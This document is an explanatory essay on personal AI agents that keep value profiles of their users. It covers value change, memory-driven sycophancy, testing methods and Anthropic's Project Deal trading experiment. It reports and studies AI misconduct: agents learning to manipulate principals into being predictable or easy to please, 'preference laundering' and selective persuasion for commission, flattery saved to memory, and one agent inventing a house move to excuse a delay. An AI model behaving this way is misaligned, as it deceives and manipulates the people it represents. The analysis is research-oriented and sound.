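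One remedy is for each agent to ask what would happen if every agent did the same, one of the less demanding methods Levine and colleagues suggest. Adam would then book one table, and saver 1's agent would send one good letter. But a considerate agent can put its principal at a disadvantage. If Adam gives up four bookings while other agents keep theirs, Peter may go without dinner.

Krier would deal with many such conflicts by having agents put a price on them. Krier once lived in a part of London where residents got cars banned from their streets at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under Krier's proposal, taxis could pay to drive through, and someone on the way to hospital could pass for free. Restaurants could similarly ask for a deposit that people lose if they cancel late. Peter would then have his own reason to want only one booking, so Adam could be both considerate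 and loyal.

Prices work less well for complaints to a regulator, because a fee that deterred saver 1 from sending 400 letters might stop a poorer saver from sending one. Krier accepts that willingness to pay shouldn't settle everything, and suggests giving each person an equal vote on community matters. Limiting how many complaints each person may send would have a similar effect. The limit would need to bind every agent, so the regulator or the providers would have to impose it.

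## Keeping the profile accurate and under the person's control

Saver 2's value profile gives return a weight of 0.4, but saver 2 has recently picked the higher-return option three times in a row, as saver 1 would. Before moving the pension from fund B to fund A, the agent should find out why the profile no longer matches saver 2's choices.

| What happened | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
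| The person changed: saver 2 had a baby and now worries about money | The entry predicted choices well until a certain date, then failed in several areas of life | Write a new entry and keep the old one with its dates |
| The agent was wrong from the start: saver 2 never cared as much about ethics as it thought | The entry rests on thin evidence and never predicted new kinds of choice | Delete the entry and recheck whatever else came from the same evidence |
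| The agent changed the person: its monthly reports showed only returns | The change follows the agent's own messages and fades when the person decides without it | Ask again away from the agent, and fix the reports |

The causes can overlap, since new parents may also ask their agents many questions about money. They are still worth trying to separate, because if the agent mistakes its own influence for a change of heart, it will record that influence as one of saver 2's values, then act on it and strengthen it.

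### How much values change

Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat a value profile as stable, which is roughly right for a person's most important values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values people consider highly important change much less than those they consider less important. Stability also varies by the kind of value. In an Australian study described in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, people answered the same questions two years apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.58 for self-direction but only 0.26 for power. Some of that apparent change is probably measurement error.

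Events can change values too. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies that found changes after military service in Afghanistan, serious illness, war and migration. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* adds leaving school, marriage, parenthood and retirement as possible causes.

Predicting how a particular event will affect a particular person is harder. Most studies compare people of different ages at one time, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a generation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that followed adults long enough to show how values develop over a lifetime. An agent that learns of saver 2's baby therefore has good reason to ask about the pension again, but not to guess the answer.

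### A ten-minute conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, a preregistered study from September 2026, gives direct evidence that talking to an AI can change what people say they value. In the study, 200 US adults completed three phases in about half an hour. In each phase they read a real request for advice posted on Reddit, wrote the advice they would give, and answered a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each request involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.

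Only the second phase involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output.

The main measure was personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

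Each term is a centred score for one of Schwartz's four groups of values, and the weights reflect the number of questions. A score of zero means that people give equal weight to their own interests and to their relations with others. All four groups started slightly below zero. The table shows how much further each chatbot group moved than the group that read the fixed text:

| Chatbot | Shift just after the conversation | In standard deviations |
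|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

These are moderate effects on a six-point scale, about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values. They were mainly on self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others.

The shift was brief. By the third phase, after one more request without AI, the chatbot groups differed from the fixed-text group by between −0.06 and +0.08, and none of the differences was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot groups moved back, and the rest because the fixed-text group had also drifted towards personal focus.

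People's opinions of the chatbot, including how much they trusted it, did not reliably predict how far they moved. An agent therefore can't rule out this kind of influence by asking whether its principal was happy with the conversation. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own chats in the advice they wrote. An agent that learns from its principal's emails could mistake its own phrases in them for the principal's.

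The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the effect may come from the extra time to think. The participants were also advising strangers, and each had only one conversation. Daily conversations about one's own life might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them.

According to the study, a profile collected straight after a conversation with an AI may partly record the effect of that conversation. If saver 2 has just spent ten minutes discussing pensions with the agent, the agent should wait until another day to ask how much ethics matters to them. It could also compare the answer with one from before the conversation.

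### Why an agent might gain by changing its principal

The chatbots in that study were not rewarded for the shift, but an agent trained on its principal's satisfaction might be. Suppose a person has saver 1's weights in half the years and saver 2's in the rest, and rates the agent each year by how good the fund seems at the time.

| What the agent does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chooses B every year | 6.4 |
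| Asks every year, then chooses | 6.7, less the burden of the question |
| Persuades the person to keep saver 1's weights, then chooses A | 6.8 |
| Persuades the person to care only about return, then chooses A | 8.0 |

The agent gets more reward by making the person predictable than by asking, because it then never has to ask and never chooses the fund that suits them less. It gets still more by making them easy to please, even though the funds are the same in every row. The agent can learn to do this without planning to manipulate anybody, because training reinforces whatever behavior tends to precede high ratings.

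Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem formally. Let *θ<sub>t</sub>* be the person's state of mind at time *t*, including their preferences and beliefs, and let *r*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *θ<sub>t</sub>*) be how highly they rate the agent's action *a<sub>t</sub>* in that state. An agent that maximises satisfaction as it occurs chooses its actions to make this total as large as possible:

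Σ *r*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *θ<sub>t</sub>*)

The difficulty is that today's action can change tomorrow's *θ*. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist and he rates each later one +100, so after three theories the system's total rating is +100.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences avoids this, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned his preferences, the agent would try to keep him one even if he later began to have doubts. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because it rewards any method of winning him over. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings resembles this, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

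Making the agent short-sighted helps only partly. Clickbait attracts readers at once but loses their trust later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to use it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows the agent to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as satisfied as they would be without the agent. When the versions disagree enough, the agent can't do anything.

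All this is theoretical, uses deliberately simple examples, and doesn't show that any personal agent now manipulates its user. There is some evidence that the underlying incentive exists. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that seeks a relationship with its user is most appealing in single conversations, where developers usually collect ratings. Using it can also make people want more AI companionship. People grow to like some more businesslike models over time, but developers who train on first impressions would tend to miss them.

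### When an old profile holds the person back

An agent can also make a person predictable by continually reminding them of who they used to be. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mentions that agents might have a hidden incentive to make preferences more predictable, but it mainly studies a problem that can arise without one. In its simulations, a person gradually adapts to changing circumstances, while an agent acts on a profile based on the past and pulls the person back towards that profile.

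In the version with one user, the person's values end up this many steps behind their circumstances:

lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

Here *α* is how strongly the agent influences the person, *λ* is how quickly the profile updates, and *w* is how quickly the person adapts. The standard settings are *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. If a step is a week, a person would be 20 weeks behind without an agent and 40 weeks behind with one. If the profile updated five times as fast, the 40-week lag would fall to 24 weeks.

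In the standard case, the profile is only 10 weeks behind the person, so the agent seems to understand them well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which people keep using the agent because it agrees with them, even though both they and the agent are out of date. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the gap between the profile and the person.

The model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best and that the agent's influence always pulls people towards their past. It also gives that influence no benefits, so these assumptions more or less guarantee the finding that less influence is always better. A real agent might help saver 2 think through the costs of parenthood and adapt sooner. The case for updating quickly is still plausible, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updates could make the system swing back and forth.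 An agent that updated after every chat would also record the brief shifts that *Deflecting the Value Compass* found. It would do better to update quickly after events such as a birth or a house move, and slowly after the person's conversations with it.

### Whether memory makes agents flatter people

Recent studies mostly find that memory and personalization make models more sycophantic, though some models hardly change. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Adding a profile of somebody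 else made little difference.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict that last finding. In 57.8% of the flattery cases it examined, at least three-quarters of the profiles led to flattery on the same question, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. But some questions may lead to flattery whatever information the model has about the user. When *PersistBench* (2026) switched memory off, sycophancy fell substantially, but about 30% of answers still failed.

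Real users' data show a similar range. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students, then had five models give personal advice with and without this information. A memory profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

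*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. Across nine models, including a description of the user generally made replies more emotionally validating. But when users asked for personal advice, it also made the models more willing to challenge how the users had framed the problem. In debates, models became more open to the user's position, and in a longer test one model gave up its own position more often when the user's objections drew on personal experience. The advice finding is mildly encouraging for personal agents, which mostly give advice. However, the study used descriptions of randomly invented people, and GPT-4o Mini judged the replies.

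Flattery does more lasting damage when the agent saves it to memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had simulated users make a dubious claim in one chat, then asked related questions in a new one. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never correct and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. Later, when the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent advised cataloguing every item.

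Across 16 models and two agent systems, later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of that difference may be because agents save the claims they already accept. Newer models failed less often, and GPT-6 Sol failed about 14% of the time overall, but a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate. In 38.8% of runs, the agent wrote down the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also traces much of the extra sycophancy in memory systems to the step where they turn conversations into notes.

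Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, and editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Editing the note cut failures from 36.3% to 30.3% on one system and from 37.9% to 31.6% on the other. So if saver 2 tells the agent it has misunderstood them, the agent should change the profile as well as apologise.

### A maintenance procedure

A profile is easier to correct if each entry shows where it came from. One of saver 2's might look like this:

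| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Doesn't want to profit from landmines |
| Recorded | 3 March 2026 |
| Evidence | Said so when the agent asked what "ethical" meant; an uncle lost a leg to one |
| Exception | Radar for civilian airports |
| Agent's influence | The agent hadn't mentioned weapons |
| Check again | March 2029, or after a major life event |

The date helps the agent tell a change from an old mistake. The evidence should stay close to what saver 2 said or did, so that the agent doesn't treat a remark as a rule. The note about influence matters if saver 2's choices later move towards funds the agent has been recommending. The agent should then look for evidence from decisions it had no part in.

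Entries should expire, but the agent can keep an expired entry as a guess and check it before relying on it for anything important. Research suggests giving a person's most important values longer than the less important ones, but it doesn't supply exact expiry dates. Three years may be reasonable for the landmines, and six months for a mild interest in funds that invest in water companies.

The agent should also show its principal what has changed in their profile, perhaps once a month: "I used to think you'd give up some return for ethics. Your last three choices suggest you wouldn't. Is that right, or was there another reason?" Even a question like this could make saver 2 doubt their own answer, as a model's explanation did for one participant in the study by Yun and colleagues. For important values, the agent should ask an open question first and show its conclusion afterwards.

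After a birth, a bereavement, a serious illness or a move abroad, the agent should ask again about the values that affect major decisions, even if its record of them has not expired. It should probably ask twice, once when a decision depends on the answer and again some months later, because it is hard to know in the first week which changes will last. If saver 2 wants to move the pension two days after the birth, the agent can move it and suggest reviewing the choice in the spring.

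### Who holds the profile

Saver 2 can do all this only if they can see and change the profile. Keeping it on their own computer is one way to make that possible. OpenClaw, one of the agent systems that Mao and colleagues tested, stores its memory as plain text files in the user's workspace, so the user can read, copy or delete them. Most people use agents that run on a company's servers, so their ability to see and change the profile depends on the law and the company's settings.

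In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, correct errors and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted. The right to move data to another company is narrower, because it covers only data the person "provided". Under European regulators' guidance, this includes records of what the person did, such as a search history, but not what a company inferred from those records. Saver 2 could therefore take years of messages to a new agent, but might have to leave behind the old agent's conclusion that they care about landmines.

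A value profile can easily contain data that European law gives extra protection, such as religious beliefs and political opinions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to information that reveals such beliefs or opinions indirectly. A record of someone's refusal to earn interest could therefore be protected, even with no mention of religion.

California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's preferences and attitudes as personal information, so consumers can ask larger businesses to disclose them. But its right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which may not include the business's own inferences.

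Companies give users different controls over memory, and these controls change often. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, users could read and delete individual memories, but deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it. In 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats, which users can inspect less easily than a list of saved memories. That October, Anthropic gave paying users of Claude a memory summary they could edit and a way to copy memories to and from other chatbots. This is a useful precedent for personal agents, because people can switch agents more easily if they can take their profile with them.

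Deletion also has to remove every copy of an entry, so a provider that offers it should say whether deletion covers backups, notes derived from the entry and any model the provider trained on this data.

### Using the profile to persuade

An agent could use what it knows about saver 2 to sell them something as well as to advise them. Suppose the provider earns a commission on fund A. Because the agent knows that saver 2 dreads working past 67, it could open with how much earlier A's returns might let them retire and leave the fund's arms manufacturers until page nine, all without saying anything false.

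*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what a person wants towards what suits the system, then serves those wishes as if they had always been the person's own. If saver 2 came to care less about ethics after a year of such messages, the agent could buy A and truthfully report that it was following the profile.

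It is uncertain how much a profile adds to an AI's persuasive power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that found an advantage of about 3 percentage points and others that found little or none. An agent that has read someone's email for years may know more about them than the systems in those studies knew about their participants, and it can try to persuade them many times.

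Company practice is somewhat worrying. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not initially in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but the ban might not cover steering saver 2 into a slightly worse fund.

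A stricter arrangement would let the agent use the profile to rank the funds but not to decide how to sell them. The agent would describe A and B to saver 2 in the same order and at the same length as to saver 1, then say which one it recommends and which profile entries it based the recommendation on. If it also disclosed the commission, saver 2 would know to read page nine.

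## Testing whether the agent represents the person

Saver 2 may agree with every line of the value profile and still end up in the wrong fund if the agent misapplies the profile to a new choice. The most direct check is whether the agent can predict choices the person makes without its help.

### A test on held-back decisions

1. Set aside some of the person's recent decisions. Leave out any with only one permitted option, and any that the agent influenced.
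2. Have the agent predict each decision from what it could have known beforehand, and give its main reason.
3. Have the same model predict them without a profile, then with only demographic details such as age and country, then with another person's profile.
4. About two weeks later, ask the person to choose again without looking up what they chose before. (For a pension or a lease, this has to be hypothetical.)

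Each comparison guards against a different mistake:

| Comparison | What it means if it does as well as the agent |
|---|---|
| Model with no profile | Most people would have made these choices |
| Demographic details | The agent may be relying on stereotypes |
| Another person's profile | Having a profile helped, but it didn't need to be this person's |
| The person's second answers | The agent predicts the person about as well as they repeat themselves |

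The other person should resemble the principal, because a completely different person's profile would be too easy to beat. *S²-MAS* (2026) describes a survey test that uses a matched profile and the majority's answer as baselines.

Suppose a tester holds back 50 of saver 2's choices. The default, which is the model with no profile, matches 30 of them (60%). The agent matches 36 (72%), and saver 2 repeats 40 (80%). The demographic guess and the other person's profile do no better than the default. Then:

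gap closed = (agent − default) / (retest − default) = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

The agent has closed 60% of the gap between a model that knows nothing about saver 2 and saver 2's own consistency.

Researchers often report a simpler ratio, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as normalized accuracy. It is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's retest accuracy. The agent's score of 90% here overstates how much it has learned about saver 2, because the default would score 75% without using any information about that person.

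The retest isn't a strict ceiling, because an agent can predict a person's choices more reliably than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has a favourite in every two-way choice but picks the other option 11% of the time at random. They will repeat about 80% of their choices, but an agent that always named the favourite would be right 89% of the time. Against that ceiling, the agent in the example has closed only about 41% of the gap. The retest can also overstate the ceiling, because people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

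Fifty choices are also too few. Suppose the agent was right and the default wrong on 10 of them, and the reverse was true on 4. That would produce the agent's lead of six, but if the two were equally accurate, the agent would still be right on at least 10 of those 14 about 9% of the time. The same proportions over 200 choices would be much less likely to arise by chance.

The tester should report average regret as well as matches, since some mistakes cost the person much more than others.

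The tester also needs to check the agent's reasons. An agent might correctly predict that saver 2 will choose B, but base that prediction only on B's popularity. To check for this, the tester can change a fact that matters to saver 2. If fund A sold its arms shares and its ethics score rose from 2 to 7, saver 2 would prefer A by 7.4 to 6.6. An agent that understood saver 2 would then predict A instead of staying with the popular choice. This test gives stronger evidence than asking people how much an answer sounds like them, as Yun and colleagues did.

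### How much of the score is personal

Leaving out a baseline can make an agent look much better than it is. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model several hundred survey answers from each of 2,058 Americans and had it predict how they had responded to 17 other tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgement. It scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the participants when they repeated the tasks. Toubia and colleagues report this as 88% of the participants' own consistency, but the model closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and that consistency. Even 56% is generous, because random guessing is an easy baseline to beat.

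Many of the same researchers then added stronger baselines for comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the earlier participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measures, such as willingness to share a particular article. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where error is measured as a fraction of the answer scale.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
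|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model beat random guessing by 0.119 with the full profile, compared with 0.105 without a profile. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic details did not significantly change accuracy.

The profile improved the correlation more. Correlation measures how well the model ranked people by their answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Whether a model predicts 3 for both or 3 and 5, each prediction is wrong by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Knowing the order may help a market researcher, but it isn't much use to an agent with one principal.

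The predictions made with full profiles were also closer to the model's answers without a profile (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to the people's real answers (0.252). GPT-4.1 made most of these predictions, and the other models that Peng and colleagues tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. A tester can run the same check on a personal agent. If the agent's answers match its default answers much more often than they match its principal's, the profile isn't having enough effect.

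Personal information improves predictions more on some subjects than on others. In Park and colleagues' study of two-hour interviews, interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer on social attitudes and asking people the same questions again. They didn't help in the economic games, where the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic details alone, and 0.21 when people played again.

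An agent can also do well on average but serve some people badly. Peng and colleagues' predictions were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three other older models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's Facebook posts. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, and often gave answers close to the middle for people at the extremes.

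The same problem could arise with the two savers. Saver 2 wants the default fund, so an agent that gave everybody B would look excellent on that choice. The tester should therefore report results separately for the choices where the default was wrong. The worked example had 20 such choices, and the agent got 10 of them right.

### Scoring the rules separately

Whether the agent keeps to the rules needs a separate score. Suppose a tester gives two agents 50 cases that depend on a rule and 50 that depend only on the principal's values:

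| | Rule cases | Value cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful but generic agent | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% |
| Personal but careless agent | 44 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 80% |

The generic agent never breaks a rule, but it does no better on values than the default. The careless agent does better on its principal's values, but it mishandles a rule about one time in eight. If the two measures were combined, both agents would score 80% and look equally good.

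The rule cases should include people who want something the rules forbid. For example, the saver should badly want fund C and say so, because an agent shows little restraint by not buying a fund the saver has never heard of. Other cases should involve permitted requests that an agent might wrongly refuse, such as Marta's one-sided letter to the guitar shop. The tester should count the two kinds of error separately, since an illegal purchase could get the principal fined, while an unnecessary refusal only wastes their time.

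### Moving the person to another country

A tester can apply the border test to the agent by keeping the profile, the options and the prices the same and changing only the country and its rules. The savers' choices should then be:

| Country | Saver 1 | Saver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, where C is unlicensed | A | B |
| Abroad, with the same rules as at home | A | B |
| Abroad, where C is licensed | C | C |
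| Abroad, where both A and C are banned | B | B |

If the agent still avoids C in a country where C is licensed, it has probably recorded a law as one of the saver's values. If it switches saver 2 to fund A in a country that has the same rules as saver 2's home country, it may have replaced saver 2's values with those of the average person there.

The tester needs to measure what share of the rule-driven choices changed correctly and what share of the others stayed the same. An agent that ignored the move would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The test should include plenty of decisions that no rule affects, such as choosing a birthday present, because otherwise an agent could do well by reconsidering everything.

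*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a related task in which a user has moved to another city without telling the agent, and asks it to recommend something local. The agent has to notice the move and still respect the user's tastes, but the task doesn't involve a change of law. Of eight combinations of model and software, seven scored between 47% and 53%, and the best scored 70%.

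### Where current benchmarks stand

Personalization benchmarks take their correct answers from different sources. *HyperTrace* (2026) lists fixed labels, replies that users chose, reference answers and scores from reward models as sources. Not all of these come from the person the agent is supposed to represent.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the procedure above. It uses 28 to 44 days of logs from 42 people, covering meals, work, shopping and other parts of daily life. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the paper tests how well 54 models predict the answers.

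With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, where chance is 25%. With the full logs, they averaged 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. Adding a written description of the person raised the average by only another 3.5 points. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 73.2%, but it also had a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. The best Claude model, Fable 5.1, reached 70.0% with the same information.

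Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to answer twice, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap the models closed. They treat 100% as the ceiling, which would put the average gain from the logs at 19% of the gap. If people would repeat only 80% of their answers, the gain would be 27% of the gap. The logs are also unusually informative, because a model wrote about half of the events to contain clues to people's preferences. In a check on four models, removing these synthetic events lowered accuracy from the logs by 2 to 11 points.

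JARVIS-Bench also tests whether a model can tell when someone would want help. Ten models judged 254 moments from 15 of the participants, who had wanted help in 111 of them. The score, called F1, combines the share of those 111 moments that a model found with the share of its offers that were wanted. Given written logs, the models scored between 54% and 70%. A program that always offered help would have scored 61%, and several models did no better than that. The models' reasons matched the person's own at most about 40% of the time. These were fairly old or small models, and newer ones may do better.

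PersonaMem-v3 covers a wider range of work, including answering questions, ranking social media posts, replying to friends and staying quiet when there is no reason to interrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, with GPT-5.5 just behind. The hardest task was preventing mistakes, such as by noticing that a user who is flying from JFK airport is asking about trains to Newark, and no model scored above 12.5% on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89% on staying quiet, while GPT-5.5 scored between 42% and 48%. An agent that interrupts without reason can be annoying even if everything it has learned about the user is correct.

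The benchmark draws on more than a million real actions on social media, but its 200 users aren't real individuals. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools data from about ten people with similar interests and builds synthetic users from the mixture. GPT-5.5 then wrote their personalities and most of the details of their lives. A high score would show that an agent can use a complicated history sensibly, but not that it can represent one real person.

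*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer a preference from a profile that mentions nothing resembling it, using 3,504 invented people. For example, a model might have to work out someone's personality from how they talk about sport, then choose a suitable way to comfort them. Standard training for personalization mainly taught models to rely on superficial similarities. But the benchmark's right answers come from general links between personality and coping strategies. A real extrovert may not want the kind of comfort that suits most extroverts, so a model with a perfect score could still be relying on a more sophisticated stereotype.

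A high leaderboard rank may not mean much to a particular user either. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and found that the overall ranking did not reflect most users' preferences. Marta would learn more by testing two agents on a few dozen of her own past choices than by comparing their published scores.

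### Project Deal

In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, AI agents made choices for people instead of only predicting them. The agents traded real belongings for 69 employees in December 2025, and Anthropic published the experiment in April 2026. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone.

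Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed, or which one was real, until they completed a survey. In the real market, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them.

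Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

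Instructions about how to bargain made no clear difference to the results. One participant told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of them as nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

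All this is good evidence about bargaining skill. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets and kept each person's instructions the same, so the price differences probably come from the models. But an agent doesn't need to know much about people to guess that they would rather pay less. For the participant who wanted to seem nice, an extra $2.68 might have been a poor result.

The experiment provides much less evidence about values. The agents could follow personal instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a heartbroken cowboy because its principal had asked it to. Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Anthropic found this uncannily accurate. The agent had correctly identified something its principal would choose, but it misjudged what they needed because it didn't know they already had one.

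Agents also misrepresented people in smaller ways. One agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, made up a recent house move to explain its slow reply.

To test whether the agents had learned each person's values, Anthropic could have run a fifth market in which each agent used an interview with a colleague similar to the person it represented. If people had liked those purchases as much as the ones based on their own interviews, it would have shown that the agents learned little about them as individuals from those interviews. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but without this comparison it is hard to know how much of that satisfaction came from personalization.

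### Matching decisions and matching reasons

A person may agree with an agent's decision and reject its reasons, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which kind of agreement people want. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

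Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The table shows what they advised someone who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement. It also shows how often, across all eight dilemmas, participants chose each kind of adviser as the one they would ask.

| What matched the person's values | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
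| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reason only | Stay home | You can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser recommended the opposite of what the person's values seemed to favour. People may want advice that offers them an alternative, as long as it respects what they care about. But the favoured decision was inferred from the questionnaire, and participants weren't asked what they would do, so some may simply have wanted to stay home.

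Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred the adviser that matched only their reasons. The adviser that matched both gained 12.9 percentage points relative to that one, although no adviser had a reliable lead.

They were less willing to rely on any of the advisers as the role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and in 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close or screening job applicants, so differences between tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. All the choices were hypothetical, so the study measures whether people said they would rely on an adviser, not whether they would follow its advice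 or let it act when something was at stake.

A provider should therefore test an agent separately for each role it offers. Someone may enjoy arguing with an agent about whether to go to a party but not want it to send the reply. The provider also has to recruit people who are reluctant to use agents, because a test that included only willing users could miss many of the people whose values are clearest. The third of participants with the strongest preferences between the competing values refused in 41% of their drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.
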